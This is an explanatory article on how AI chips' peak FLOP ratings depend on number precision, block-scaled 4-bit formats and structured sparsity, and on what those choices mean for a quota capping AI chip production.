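# Low-precision number formats, sparsity and peak FLOP ratings of AI chips: how a chip quota should count them

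## What does an AI chip's FLOP rating measure?

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running a neural network requires. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Makers advertise the speed of these chips in floating-point operations per second. US regulators derive a score from this figure for export controls, and a government or treaty could also use the figure to limit world production of AI chips. But a single chip has several such ratings. For NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, they range from 34 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations per second.

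### Operations, bits and matrices

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format whose movable point lets very large and very small values take up the same space. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, as the usual measure of a chip's performance. A TFLOP/s is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, and a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion (10^15). Datasheets usually write "TFLOPS", or "TOPS" for whole-number arithmetic.

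Precision is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 takes 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 take 16, and FP8 takes 8. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that formats with more bits are more exact but need more storage and computation. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have moved from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, so a FLOP/s figure means little without its precision.

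Running a neural network mostly means repeating one calculation. A layer of the network multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of weights, which are numbers set during training. To get each output number, the chip multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the products. Each step has the form A × B + C, where C is the running total, and engineers call it a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Datasheets count a MAC as two operations. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so one pass through it takes 16.8 million MACs, or 33.6 million FLOP. When the chip processes many input lists together, the lists also form a grid, and the chip multiplies two matrices.

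Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a series of matrix multiplications with small number-by-number steps in between. Chipmakers have built their hardware around these multiplications. According to *SPAD* (2025), a paper on specialised chips for language models, the H100 has 528 "tensor cores" that do only matrix arithmetic, and Google's TPUs use large arrays of multipliers for the same purpose. Everything else a network needs runs on general-purpose units with a much lower top speed. An AI chip's headline FLOP rating is the top speed of its matrix hardware.

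### One chip, several ratings

The H100's 16-bit rating is a product of three numbers. NVIDIA (2022), in *NVIDIA Hopper Architecture In-Depth*, gives the layout: 132 processing blocks with four tensor cores each, which makes 528 tensor cores. Lockwood, whose online notes cover supercomputer hardware, supplies the rest. On BF16 numbers each tensor core completes 512 MACs per tick of the chip's clock, or 1,024 FLOP. The whole chip therefore completes 528 × 1,024 = 540,672 FLOP per tick. At the relevant setting the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so:

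528 cores × 1,024 FLOP per tick × 1.83 billion ticks per second ≈ 989 TFLOP/s

This figure can be calculated without running a program. Engineers call it a peak rating because it is the speed the chip would reach if every tensor core did useful work in every clock cycle. It is also a dense rating, meaning that it includes only operations the chip actually carries out.

Each tensor core completes twice as many MACs per tick on FP8 numbers, because shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. The same calculation then gives 1,979 TFLOP/s, still dense. The third figure, 3,958 TFLOP/s, is the FP8 rating with structured sparsity, where two of every four weights are zero and the hardware skips them. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, though Lockwood writes that the GPU "doesn't actually do twice as much math".

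Lockwood tabulates the peaks for the SXM version of the H100, the one that goes into large AI servers. All figures are in TFLOP/s.

| Format | Bits per number | General-purpose cores | Tensor cores, dense | Tensor cores, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 33.5 | 66.9 | – |
| FP32 | 32 | 66.9 | – | – |
| BF16 | 16 | 133.8 | 989.4 | 1,978.9 |
| FP8 | 8 | – | 1,978.9 | 3,957.8 |

The H100's BF16 rating with sparsity and its dense FP8 rating are both 1,979. It is easy to be wrong by a factor of two, because the specification table on NVIDIA's product page lists the larger figures, 1,979 for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, with an asterisk on each row's label. NVIDIA (2024) explains in a footnote to an H100 datasheet that the asterisk marks figures with sparsity, which are half as large without it.

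The name "H100" also covers more than one version of the chip. The full piece of silicon has 576 tensor cores, but the SXM version uses 528 and the original PCIe card 456. The H100 NVL, a later card, is rated at 1,671 TFLOP/s in BF16 with sparsity and about 835 without it, roughly 16% below the SXM version.

A FLOP rating also depends on the choice of clock speed. The table's FP32 figure assumes 1.98 GHz and its BF16 figure 1.83 GHz. Lockwood shows how much this choice can matter, using the example of the A100, the H100's predecessor, in the benchmark that ranks the world's supercomputers, where entrants calculate their own theoretical peak. The A100 can reach 1,410 MHz. NVIDIA used 1,305 MHz, the speed the chip could hold at its power limit during the benchmark, while the supercomputer maker HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. The highest of these speeds gives a peak 29% above the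 lowest for identical hardware. HPE/Cray had a reason to choose a low speed, because a lower theoretical peak makes the measured result look more efficient. Under a quota, a maker would also want a low official figure, but to fit more chips under the limit.

### Peak speed and sustained speed

Sustained speed is the rate a chip keeps up on a real workload, and it is always below the peak. One cause is the work that tensor cores cannot do. *Scaling on GPUs*, a set of university course slides, breaks down the running time of BERT, an early language model. Matrix operations make up nearly 100% of its FLOP but only about 60% of its running time, while normalisation and other number-by-number steps account for under 1% of the FLOP and more than 35% of the time. Even if the tensor cores ran at peak speed whenever they had work, the average over the whole job could not exceed about 60% of peak.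 The other cause is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch from memory per second, because the chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. NVIDIA uses the roofline model, in which a workload's speed cannot exceed either the chip's peak or the bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the workload performs per byte fetched. On an H100 with 989 TFLOP/s at BF16 and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, a workload needs about 295 operations per byte to reach the chip's rating.

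Running a language model often falls far short of that. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). In decode for a single user, the chip fetches every weight to produce each token and uses it for one MAC. A model with 8 billion weights in BF16 takes up 16 GB, so an H100 can fetch it about 209 times a second. That yields 209 tokens a second and about 3.35 TFLOP/s, a third of one percent of the peak rating. Operators serve many users in one batch so that each fetched weight is used for more MACs, but by the same arithmetic they would need nearly 300 users at once to reach the peak, and more in practice, since each user's conversation takes up bandwidth too. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator for AI hardware, reports a matching result for Llama-3 8B with one user. There, 10% more memory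 bandwidth shortened decode time by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s did not shorten it at all. Bandwidth limits prefill much less. For the Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill. Hardware trends have made the mismatch worse. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold.

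### What a production cap could count

A limit on AI chip production needs a unit, and the obvious options are chips, wafers and performance. Chips are the easiest to understand, but they keep getting faster. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that continued, making the same number of chips each year would add about ten times as much computing power per year after five years. Computing power can outpace chip counts even within months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled because the mix shifted to stronger models.

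A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips. If a quota counted wafers, inspectors would have few places to visit, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Makers would also gain nothing by merging two small chips into one large one. But a wafer quota would not limit gains from better designs, such as adding support for a shorter number format to get more operations per second out of the same area of silicon.

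A cap on performance most directly limits how much AI computation the world can do, which is presumably the policy's goal. It also lets a regulator count large and small chips on a single scale. But the regulator must choose one performance figure for each chip, and that choice can greatly change how many chips are allowed. Under a cap of one million PFLOP/s, manufacturers could make about 1,010,000 H100s if the regulator counted dense BF16 operations, but about 253,000 if it counted FP8 operations with sparsity.

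### The H100-equivalent

People who track AI hardware have the same problem, and many use the H100 as a yardstick. A chip's H100-equivalent, or H100e, is its performance divided by that of an H100. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was so common, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total with twenty-odd zeros. The unit was still in use in January 2026, when the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue. That month, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI compute at over 15 million H100e.

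A chip's rating still depends on precision after it is divided by a reference chip's rating. The ratio is stable as long as both chips double their speed each time the number of bits halves. The A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s at BF16 and 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, which is about 0.32 H100e in both cases. But the A100 has no FP8 mode. One row of NVIDIA's 2022 launch table compared its 16-bit speed with the H100's FP8 speed, which made the H100 look 6.4 times as fast instead of 3.2 times and would make the A100 worth 0.16 H100e. Epoch AI notes that the choice of format makes little difference in most cases, since speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits. A quota also has to deal with chips for which the format does matter, and chipmakers would have a reason to produce more of them.

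Errors also arise when a total is quoted without its precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 20 million H100e. A reader who mistook this for an 8-bit figure would get 10 million.

At any precision, an H100e count reflects a chip's peak speed rather than its sustained speed. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy that relies on paper specifications. IFP, a US think tank, points out that the H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but runs AI models better because it has six stacks of newer memory, compared with the H100's five older ones. By peak FLOP/s, it still counts as one H100e. The discrepancy also appears in world totals. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through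 long tasks step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, based on an index that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. Total 8-bit computing power, which H100e counts track, grew 2.6-fold.

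## Why can a chip do more operations per second with fewer bits?

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, which is an engineering compromise. The circuit that multiplies the numbers shrinks to about a quarter of its size, but the circuits that add up the products shrink much less, and the wires that bring in the numbers can carry only twice as many. Chipmakers can choose a speedup other than doubling. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 4-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's GB300 chips as six times as fast as 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, rather than the four times that the usual pattern would give.

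### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One sign bit makes it positive or negative, a few exponent bits set its rough size, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, fill in the finer digits. If S, E and M are these three fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of mantissa bits, then:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

The bias is a constant for each format and makes negative exponents possible. The leading 1 takes up no storage. When E is 0, the formula omits the leading 1 and the value becomes (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × M / 2^m, so the format can also represent zero and a few very small numbers.

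*OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) applies these rules to short formats. It is a standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared hardware designs, and was written by employees of Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. It names each format by its field sizes, so E4M3 has a sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. E4M3 has a bias of 7, so the code 0 1000 100, with E = 8 and M = 4, represents 2^(8 − 7) × (1 + 4/8) = 3.

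More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values. The FP8 and FP4 limits below come from the standard, while the others follow from the formula with a bias of 15 for FP16 and 127 for BF16.

| Format | Layout | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap just above 1 | Nearest value to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | E5M10 | 65,504 | 0.00000006 | 1/1,024 | 0.09998 |
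| BF16 | E8M7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^−41 | 1/128 | 0.1001 |
| FP8 | E5M2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 1/4 | 0.0938 |
| FP8 | E4M3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1/8 | 0.1016 |
| FP4 | E2M1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but split them differently between exponent and mantissa. FP16 has steps one-eighth the size of BF16's, but its range is so small that 256 × 256 overflows it. BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range in much coarser steps. The two FP8 formats involve a similar trade-off, since E4M3 has steps half the size of E5M2's but its maximum value is only 1/128 as large.

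FP4 is short enough to list in full. It has sixteen codes:

| Exponent and mantissa bits | 00 0 | 00 1 | 01 0 | 01 1 | 10 0 | 10 1 | 11 0 | 11 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Sign bit 1 | −0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −6 |

FP4 can represent fifteen different numbers, since 0 and −0 are equal. It has no code for infinity or for an invalid result, and hardware clamps anything beyond 6 to 6. The value 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20% either way.

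### Why multipliers shrink so quickly

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their significands, which are the mantissas with the leading 1 put back. As in long multiplication on paper, every bit of one significand multiplies every bit of the other, so two n-bit significands produce n × n one-bit products, which the circuit adds together. The multiplier's area and energy therefore grow roughly with n².

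| Format | Significand bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

The count falls fourfold from BF16 to E4M3 and fourfold again from E4M3 to FP4. If a multiplier's area depended only on this count, 16 FP4 multipliers would fit in the area of one BF16 multiplier.

The saving is smaller for a complete arithmetic unit, because the multiplier is only one part of it. *TransDot* (2026) estimates the energy use of a multi-format unit from its finished 12-nanometre layout. With the running total in FP32, the unit uses 1.80 picojoules per FLOP on FP16 numbers, 0.84 on FP8 and 0.41 on FP4. Each halving of the bits cuts the energy per FLOP by slightly more than half, well short of a fourfold reduction.

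Even that saving depends on processing more numbers in each clock cycle. When the same unit handles one number at a time, moving from FP16 to FP8 lowers the energy only from 2.76 to 2.21 picojoules per FLOP, or 20%, because much of the circuit stays active regardless of the number's length.

### Adders, accumulators and wires

Adding floating-point numbers takes more steps than multiplying them. The chip must compare the exponents, shift one number so that the binary points line up, add, and shift the sum back into standard form. *INT v.s. FP* (2025), a comparison of low-bit formats, counts separate circuits for each of these steps. At the same bit width, floating-point multipliers are usually smaller than whole-number multipliers, but floating-point adders are larger.

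The running total also needs more bits than the inputs. If a chip kept it in E4M3, the next value after 256 would be 288, so once the total reached 256, adding any product below 16 would leave it unchanged. A layer that sums 4,096 products would lose most of them. Chips therefore accumulate in higher precision, typically FP32, even when the inputs have only four bits.

*MX-Like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration* (2026) breaks down the silicon area of multiply-accumulate circuits for many short formats, and the accumulator takes up 39–66% of it. Exponent bits make the accumulator larger still, because products of very different sizes need a wider adder to line up. As the width of the aligned sum grew from 11 to 67 bits, the area of the unit grew 4.9-fold and its power 2.6-fold. A design that multiplied 6-bit numbers by 4-bit numbers used only 9% less area and 20% less power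 than one that multiplied FP8 by FP8, though part of the saving went into a more elaborate scale factor of the kind described below.

Designers limit the hardware needed for accumulation by letting several products share one accumulator. Each output number is a sum of products, called a dot product. With shorter numbers, a tensor core can compute a longer dot product at once. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which proposes another 4-bit format, current matrix units need dot products 64 numbers long for 4-bit arithmetic to run at twice the 8-bit speed. The unit then adds to its high-precision total once per 64 products.

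Halving the length of a number usually doubles a chip's operations per second, and no more, because the input path has a fixed width. A path 256 bits wide brings in 16 BF16, 32 FP8 or 64 FP4 numbers per clock tick. *MFSA* (2026) describes a matrix unit in which shorter numbers share the wide input path and much of the arithmetic circuitry, with the design goal that speed rises in proportion as precision falls. A given memory bandwidth also delivers twice as many numbers when each is half as long. The multiplier alone might allow four times as many FP8 as BF16 operations, but a chip that reached that rate by lengthening its dot products would need twice as many bits per tick, so vendors usually only double the rate. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run FP8 at twice the speed of BF16, and the GB200 version runs FP4 at four times the speed of BF16.

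### Sharing one scale among many numbers

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest non-zero value, while the weights in a neural network layer can differ in size by factors of thousands. Block scaling works around this by giving each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. The chip stores each number as an FP4 code, and the true value is the code multiplied by the scale.

Multiplying two blocks takes little circuitry because the scales factor out of the sum. The hardware multiplies and adds the FP4 codes first, then applies the two scales once, to the total for the block. This inner sum can be exact because every product of two FP4 values is a multiple of 0.25 no larger than 36, so a 13-bit whole-number adder can hold the sum of 16 of them without rounding. Tensor cores on Blackwell chips then add the scaled block totals in higher precision and return an FP32 result.

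The two main 4-bit formats differ in block size and scale format. MXFP4, part of the Open Compute standard, has 32 numbers per block and an 8-bit scale in E8M0, a format with only an exponent. The scale can therefore only be a power of two, from 2^−127 to 2^127. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has 16 numbers per block and an FP8 scale in E4M3, which also allows values between the powers of two. Because E4M3 has a much narrower range than E8M0, NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole tensor, meaning the full grid of numbers, such as all the weights of a layer.

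For example, suppose a block contains the neighbouring weights 0.90, −0.43, 0.30, −0.20, 0.14, 0.09, −0.05 and 0.02. Suppose also that 0.90 is the largest weight in the block, so it sets the scale in both formats, and that the largest weight in the whole tensor is 2.0.

For MXFP4, the reference rule from Rouhani and colleagues sets the scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest value and dividing it by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. Here the scale is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. Dividing 0.90 by 0.125 gives 7.2, which the hardware clamps to 6, so the stored value is 6 × 0.125 = 0.75.

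For NVFP4, the ideal scale is 0.90 / 6 = 0.15, which maps 0.90 exactly to 6. The software first multiplies this scale by a tensor-wide factor, 6 × 448 / 2.0 = 1,344, so that the largest possible block scale, 2.0 / 6, becomes 448, the top of E4M3. The result is 201.6, which falls between the E4M3 values 192 and 208. The block stores the nearer one, 208, so its effective scale is 208 / 1,344 ≈ 0.1548. Dividing 0.90 by this scale gives 5.8, which rounds to 6 and decodes to 0.929.

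| Original | FP4 value in both formats | MXFP4 result | MXFP4 error | NVFP4 result | NVFP4 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.929 | 0.029 |
| −0.43 | −3 | −0.375 | 0.055 | −0.464 | 0.034 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.310 | 0.010 |
| −0.20 | −1.5 | −0.188 | 0.013 | −0.232 | 0.032 |
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.155 | 0.015 |
| 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.013 |
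| −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.063 | 0.013 | −0.077 | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

The FP4 codes happen to be the same in both formats, so the whole difference comes from the scale. The root-mean-square error is 0.061 for MXFP4 and 0.024 for NVFP4. Most of the gap comes from the largest weight, and MXFP4 is closer on two of the small weights.

NVIDIA prefers to round MXFP4 scales up, because clamped values caused problems when it trained models in the 8-bit version of the format. Here, rounding up would give a scale of 0.25. The weight 0.90 would become 1.00, −0.05 would become zero, and the root-mean-square error would be 0.053. In the worst case, rounding up leaves the codes for ±4 and ±6 unused throughout the block.

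The largest weight in the example happens to suit MXFP4 badly. If it had been 0.75, a power-of-two scale would have fitted it exactly. But NVFP4 would still have the advantage of smaller blocks. With a scale of 0.125, every weight smaller than about 0.031 rounds to zero, so one large weight can cause up to 31 small neighbours to become zero in MXFP4, but at most 15 in NVFP4. Neither format completely removes the need for longer numbers. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that some layers had to stay in BF16 to train models at full accuracy.

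### What a 4-bit number really takes up

Scales take up space too. A block of k numbers with d bits each and a scale of w bits needs w + k × d bits. For MXFP4 that is 8 + 32 × 4 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. For NVFP4 it is 8 + 16 × 4 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per number, and the single FP32 scale for the tensor adds almost nothing. The 4,096 × 4,096 layer from the previous section takes up 33.6 MB in BF16, 8.9 MB in MXFP4 and 9.4 MB in NVFP4. Any conversion rule that multiplies a chip's operations by the bits per number has to specify whether an NVFP4 number counts as 4 bits or 4.5, because using 4.5 makes the result 12.5% higher.

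The formats are still changing. *MXCode* (Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues, 2026) mentions version 1.1.0 of the Open Compute standard, released in October 2026, which still defines MXFP4 with 32 numbers per block and a power-of-two scale. It also tests a newer variant with 16 numbers per block and an E5M3 scale without a sign bit. That scale ranges from 2^−17 to 114,688, compared with 2^−9 to 448 for E4M3, so the format needs no tensor-wide scale and still takes 4.5 bits per number.

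A chip can also store numbers at a different precision from the one it calculates in. Kolhe and colleagues compress weights to about 2 bits each by replacing every group of four weights with an index into a table of 256 typical groups. The chip looks up each group and multiplies its weights as ordinary FP4 numbers. The model takes up roughly half the memory it would in MXFP4 or NVFP4, but the chip's FLOP rating doesn't change. A regulator who inferred a chip's working precision from the size of the models on it would therefore get the wrong answer.

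### The ratio between formats is a design choice

Chipmakers add 4-bit modes to circuits that already exist for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which can take little extra area. In TransDot, the logic for FP4 takes only 3.9% extra area, yet the unit does twice as many operations per second on FP4 as on FP8. Block scales also take up area. Applying a power-of-two scale takes only an exponent addition or a shift, as *Cruella* (2026) points out, whereas the FP8 scale in NVFP4 needs a multiplier. In the study of MX-like tensor cores, a multiplier for such fractional scales took up as much as 36% of the circuit's area. HiFloat4, whose blocks have 64 numbers, adds only about a third as much area as NVFP4 to an existing matrix unit and uses about 10% less power.

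Within a fixed silicon budget, then, a designer can favour one format over another. More FP4 speed requires more small multipliers, wider input paths and more scale logic, and the room for them can come from circuits for longer numbers. NVIDIA's two Blackwell versions illustrate the range:

| Format | GB200 speed relative to BF16 | GB300 speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP6 | 2× | 2× |
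| MXFP4 and NVFP4 | 4× | 6× |

The FP6 row breaks the pattern in the other direction because Blackwell chips run FP6 at the same speed as FP8, so the smaller format saves memory without adding operations per second. This applies to both 6-bit formats in the Open Compute standard, E3M2, with values up to 28, and E2M3, with values up to 7.5.

An integer format and a floating-point format of the same length can run at different speeds on one chip. INT8 has no exponent. Its 256 codes stand for evenly spaced whole numbers, so the chip can add their products without shifting them first. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) compares circuits built for a single format and estimates that a multiply-accumulate takes 53% more circuitry in E4M3 than in INT8, or 183% more if the E4M3 unit accumulates in FP32. By these estimates, INT8 should be the faster format.

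A circuit that serves many formats can reverse this order and run FP8 faster than INT8. Such a circuit already has floating-point adders for its longer formats, so its speed is limited by multiplier width. A number in E4M3, an FP8 format, has a significand of only four bits, while an INT8 number needs a multiplier about twice as wide. The MFSA design therefore runs INT8 through its FP16 multipliers, at FP16's speed, and INT4 through its FP8 multipliers. *Precision-Scalable Microscaling Datapaths with Optimized Reduction Tree for Efficient NPU Integration* (2025) describes a unit that completes 2 operations per clock tick in INT8, 8 in FP8 or FP6 and 16 in FP4, so its "8-bit speed" could mean either 2 or 8 operations per tick.

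A chip's speed in one number format does not determine its speed in another, so a quota's count depends on the format it uses. If two chips have the same BF16 speed, but one has the GB200's ratio of FP4 to BF16 speed and the other has the GB300's, a rule based on BF16 counts them as equal, while a rule based on FP4 counts one as 1.5 times the other. Chipmakers decide how large that gap is and can widen it in their next design without adding any BF16 speed.

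## What does structured sparsity add to a rating?

From the A100 to Blackwell, NVIDIA's ratings with structured sparsity are twice its dense ratings. Both ratings are for the same number of multipliers, and a model usually benefits from sparsity only if someone has first deleted half of its weights. In recent tests on language models, sparsity made individual layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast and whole models at most about 1.3 times as fast. Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip, has a sparse rating only 1.43 times its dense rating, and NVIDIA claims that most models can use its sparsity feature without retraining.

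### How four multiplications count as eight

Trained networks contain many weights close to zero, which contribute little to the output. Deleting them saves time only if the hardware can quickly find the weights that remain. When the zeros are scattered at random, the list of the remaining weights' positions can take twice as much memory as the 8-bit weights. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes a more regular scheme that NVIDIA introduced with the A100, called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two weights in every group of four must be zero. The chip stores the other two and records each one's position in the group with a 2-bit number.

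Suppose a layer computes one output from eight inputs:

| | Group 1 | | | | Group 2 | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Original weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pruning keeps the two largest weights in each group, ignoring signs. The chip stores the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 with the positions 0, 2, 1 and 3. It uses the positions to select the four matching inputs and computes:

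0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.3

The tensor core does four multiply-accumulates, or 8 FLOP, but the sparse rating counts all eight from the original sum, or 16 FLOP. The result also differs from the 2.6 that the original weights give.

The rating exactly doubles because every group supplies two weights, so a tensor core with four multipliers always covers eight positions per clock cycle. If a group has three zeros, the chip still stores two values and gains no further speed. The A100's rating therefore goes from 312 to 624 TFLOP/s at BF16, and from 624 to 1,248 trillion operations per second at INT8. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* gives a formula for the same conversion, under which a processor with 50 dense TOPS has 100 sparse TOPS. Qualcomm competes with NVIDIA and usually quotes dense figures for its own processors, so it has an interest in the distinction.

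Sparsity reduces memory use by less than it reduces arithmetic, because it also requires storing the positions of the remaining weights. In FP8, the four stored weights and their positions take 40 bits, compared with 64 for the eight original weights, a saving of 38%. In 16-bit formats, the saving is 44%.

### Pruning and retraining

A user who runs an ordinary model on an A100 or H100 gets the dense speed. To get more, Mishra and colleagues recommend training the model normally, deleting the two smallest weights in each group, and then repeating the whole training run from the remaining weights while keeping the deleted ones at zero. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, which they justify by the savings over the days or months the finished model is in use.

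The speed-up applies only to running the model. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and multiplies by the same weight grid with its rows and columns swapped. The zeros would have to fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns to speed up that pass too.

With full retraining, accuracy in the 2021 study barely changed. The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 76.1% dense and 76.2% sparse. The translation model GNMT went from 24.6 to 24.9 on the BLEU scale, where higher is better. The language model BERT-Large scored 91.9 on a question-answering test, both dense and sparse. Some compact image models lost accuracy. MobileNet v2 fell from 71.55% to 69.56%, and recovered only when its weights were reordered before pruning so that large ones were less likely to share a group.

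These results are weak evidence about today's language models. BERT-Large has about 340 million weights, and Mishra and colleagues left open how sparsity would affect models trained to the limits of their capacity. Even in 2021, only large matrix multiplications came close to running twice as fast on the A100.

### Accuracy on large language models

Because retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to prune it once and adjust the remaining weights. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, tested three such methods on two open models, Qwen3-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and not the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. SparseGPT, the best of the three methods, reduced the average score on four tests (mathematics, science, instruction following and programming)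 from 71.7 to 60.3 on Qwen3-32B and from 73.9 to 65.2 on Seed-OSS-36B. Another method, Wanda, reduced the averages to 19.0 and 9.9.

Lee and colleagues then kept half of the feed-forward weights dense and applied the 2:4 pattern to the rest. When they chose carefully which weights to keep, the averages were 70.8 and 73.1, close to the originals. But the speedup was smaller, and on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, the models produced tokens at most 1.2 times as fast as the dense versions in FP8.

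Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured how much retraining a smaller model needs. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B in FP8. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, of which Qin used 250.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
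| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse-Llama) | 8.19 | 63.2% |

Without retraining, the sparse model is useless for mathematics. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, it predicts text almost as well as Sparse-Llama, a public model with much longer retraining, but solves half as many math problems. A developer who checked only perplexity would think the shorter retraining was enough. Sparse-Llama does at least as well as the dense model on GSM8K, although its perplexity is 29% higher. It also learned from different data, so longer retraining may not explain the whole gap between the two sparse models.

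### Measured speed and the doubled rating

Qin also timed the layers that multiply inputs by weights, on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The datasheet gain is a factor of two in every row below.

| GPU | Generation | Format | Measured speed-up from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | Ada | FP8 | 1.65× |
| H100 | Hopper | FP8 | 1.42× |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | FP8 | 1.33× |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | NVFP4 | 1.40× |

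If an H100 reached its dense rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s and sparsity made it 1.42 times as fast, it would run at about 2,810 TFLOP/s by the datasheet's counting method, well below the advertised 3,958.

Whole models gain less from sparsity, because attention and other steps stay dense. On an H100, the sparse FP8 model processed prompts 27% faster than the dense one, at 74,600 tokens a second compared with 58,900. With 64 users in a batch, the sparse model generated answers 16% faster. In BF16, sparsity did not speed up prompt processing.

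### Why few people use it

Halving a model's precision is a better way to double its speed than structured sparsity. In Qin's tests on two 8-billion-weight models, the sparse 16-bit version had 5 to 16 times the numerical error of dense FP8. The H100 has the same rating for sparse 16-bit and dense FP8, but the sparse version's sparse-weight layers ran at only 74% of dense FP8's speed.

Pruning causes a much larger error than rounding because it discards half the values, while rounding keeps all of them approximately. If the weights follow a bell curve, the two smallest in magnitude in each group of four account for about 13% of the sum of squares. Losing them causes an error of about 36% (the square root of 0.13), even if the chip stores the other two exactly. On the same data, the error is 0.6% for dense INT8 and 11.7% for dense INT4. Rounding would cause as much error as pruning only below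 3 bits.

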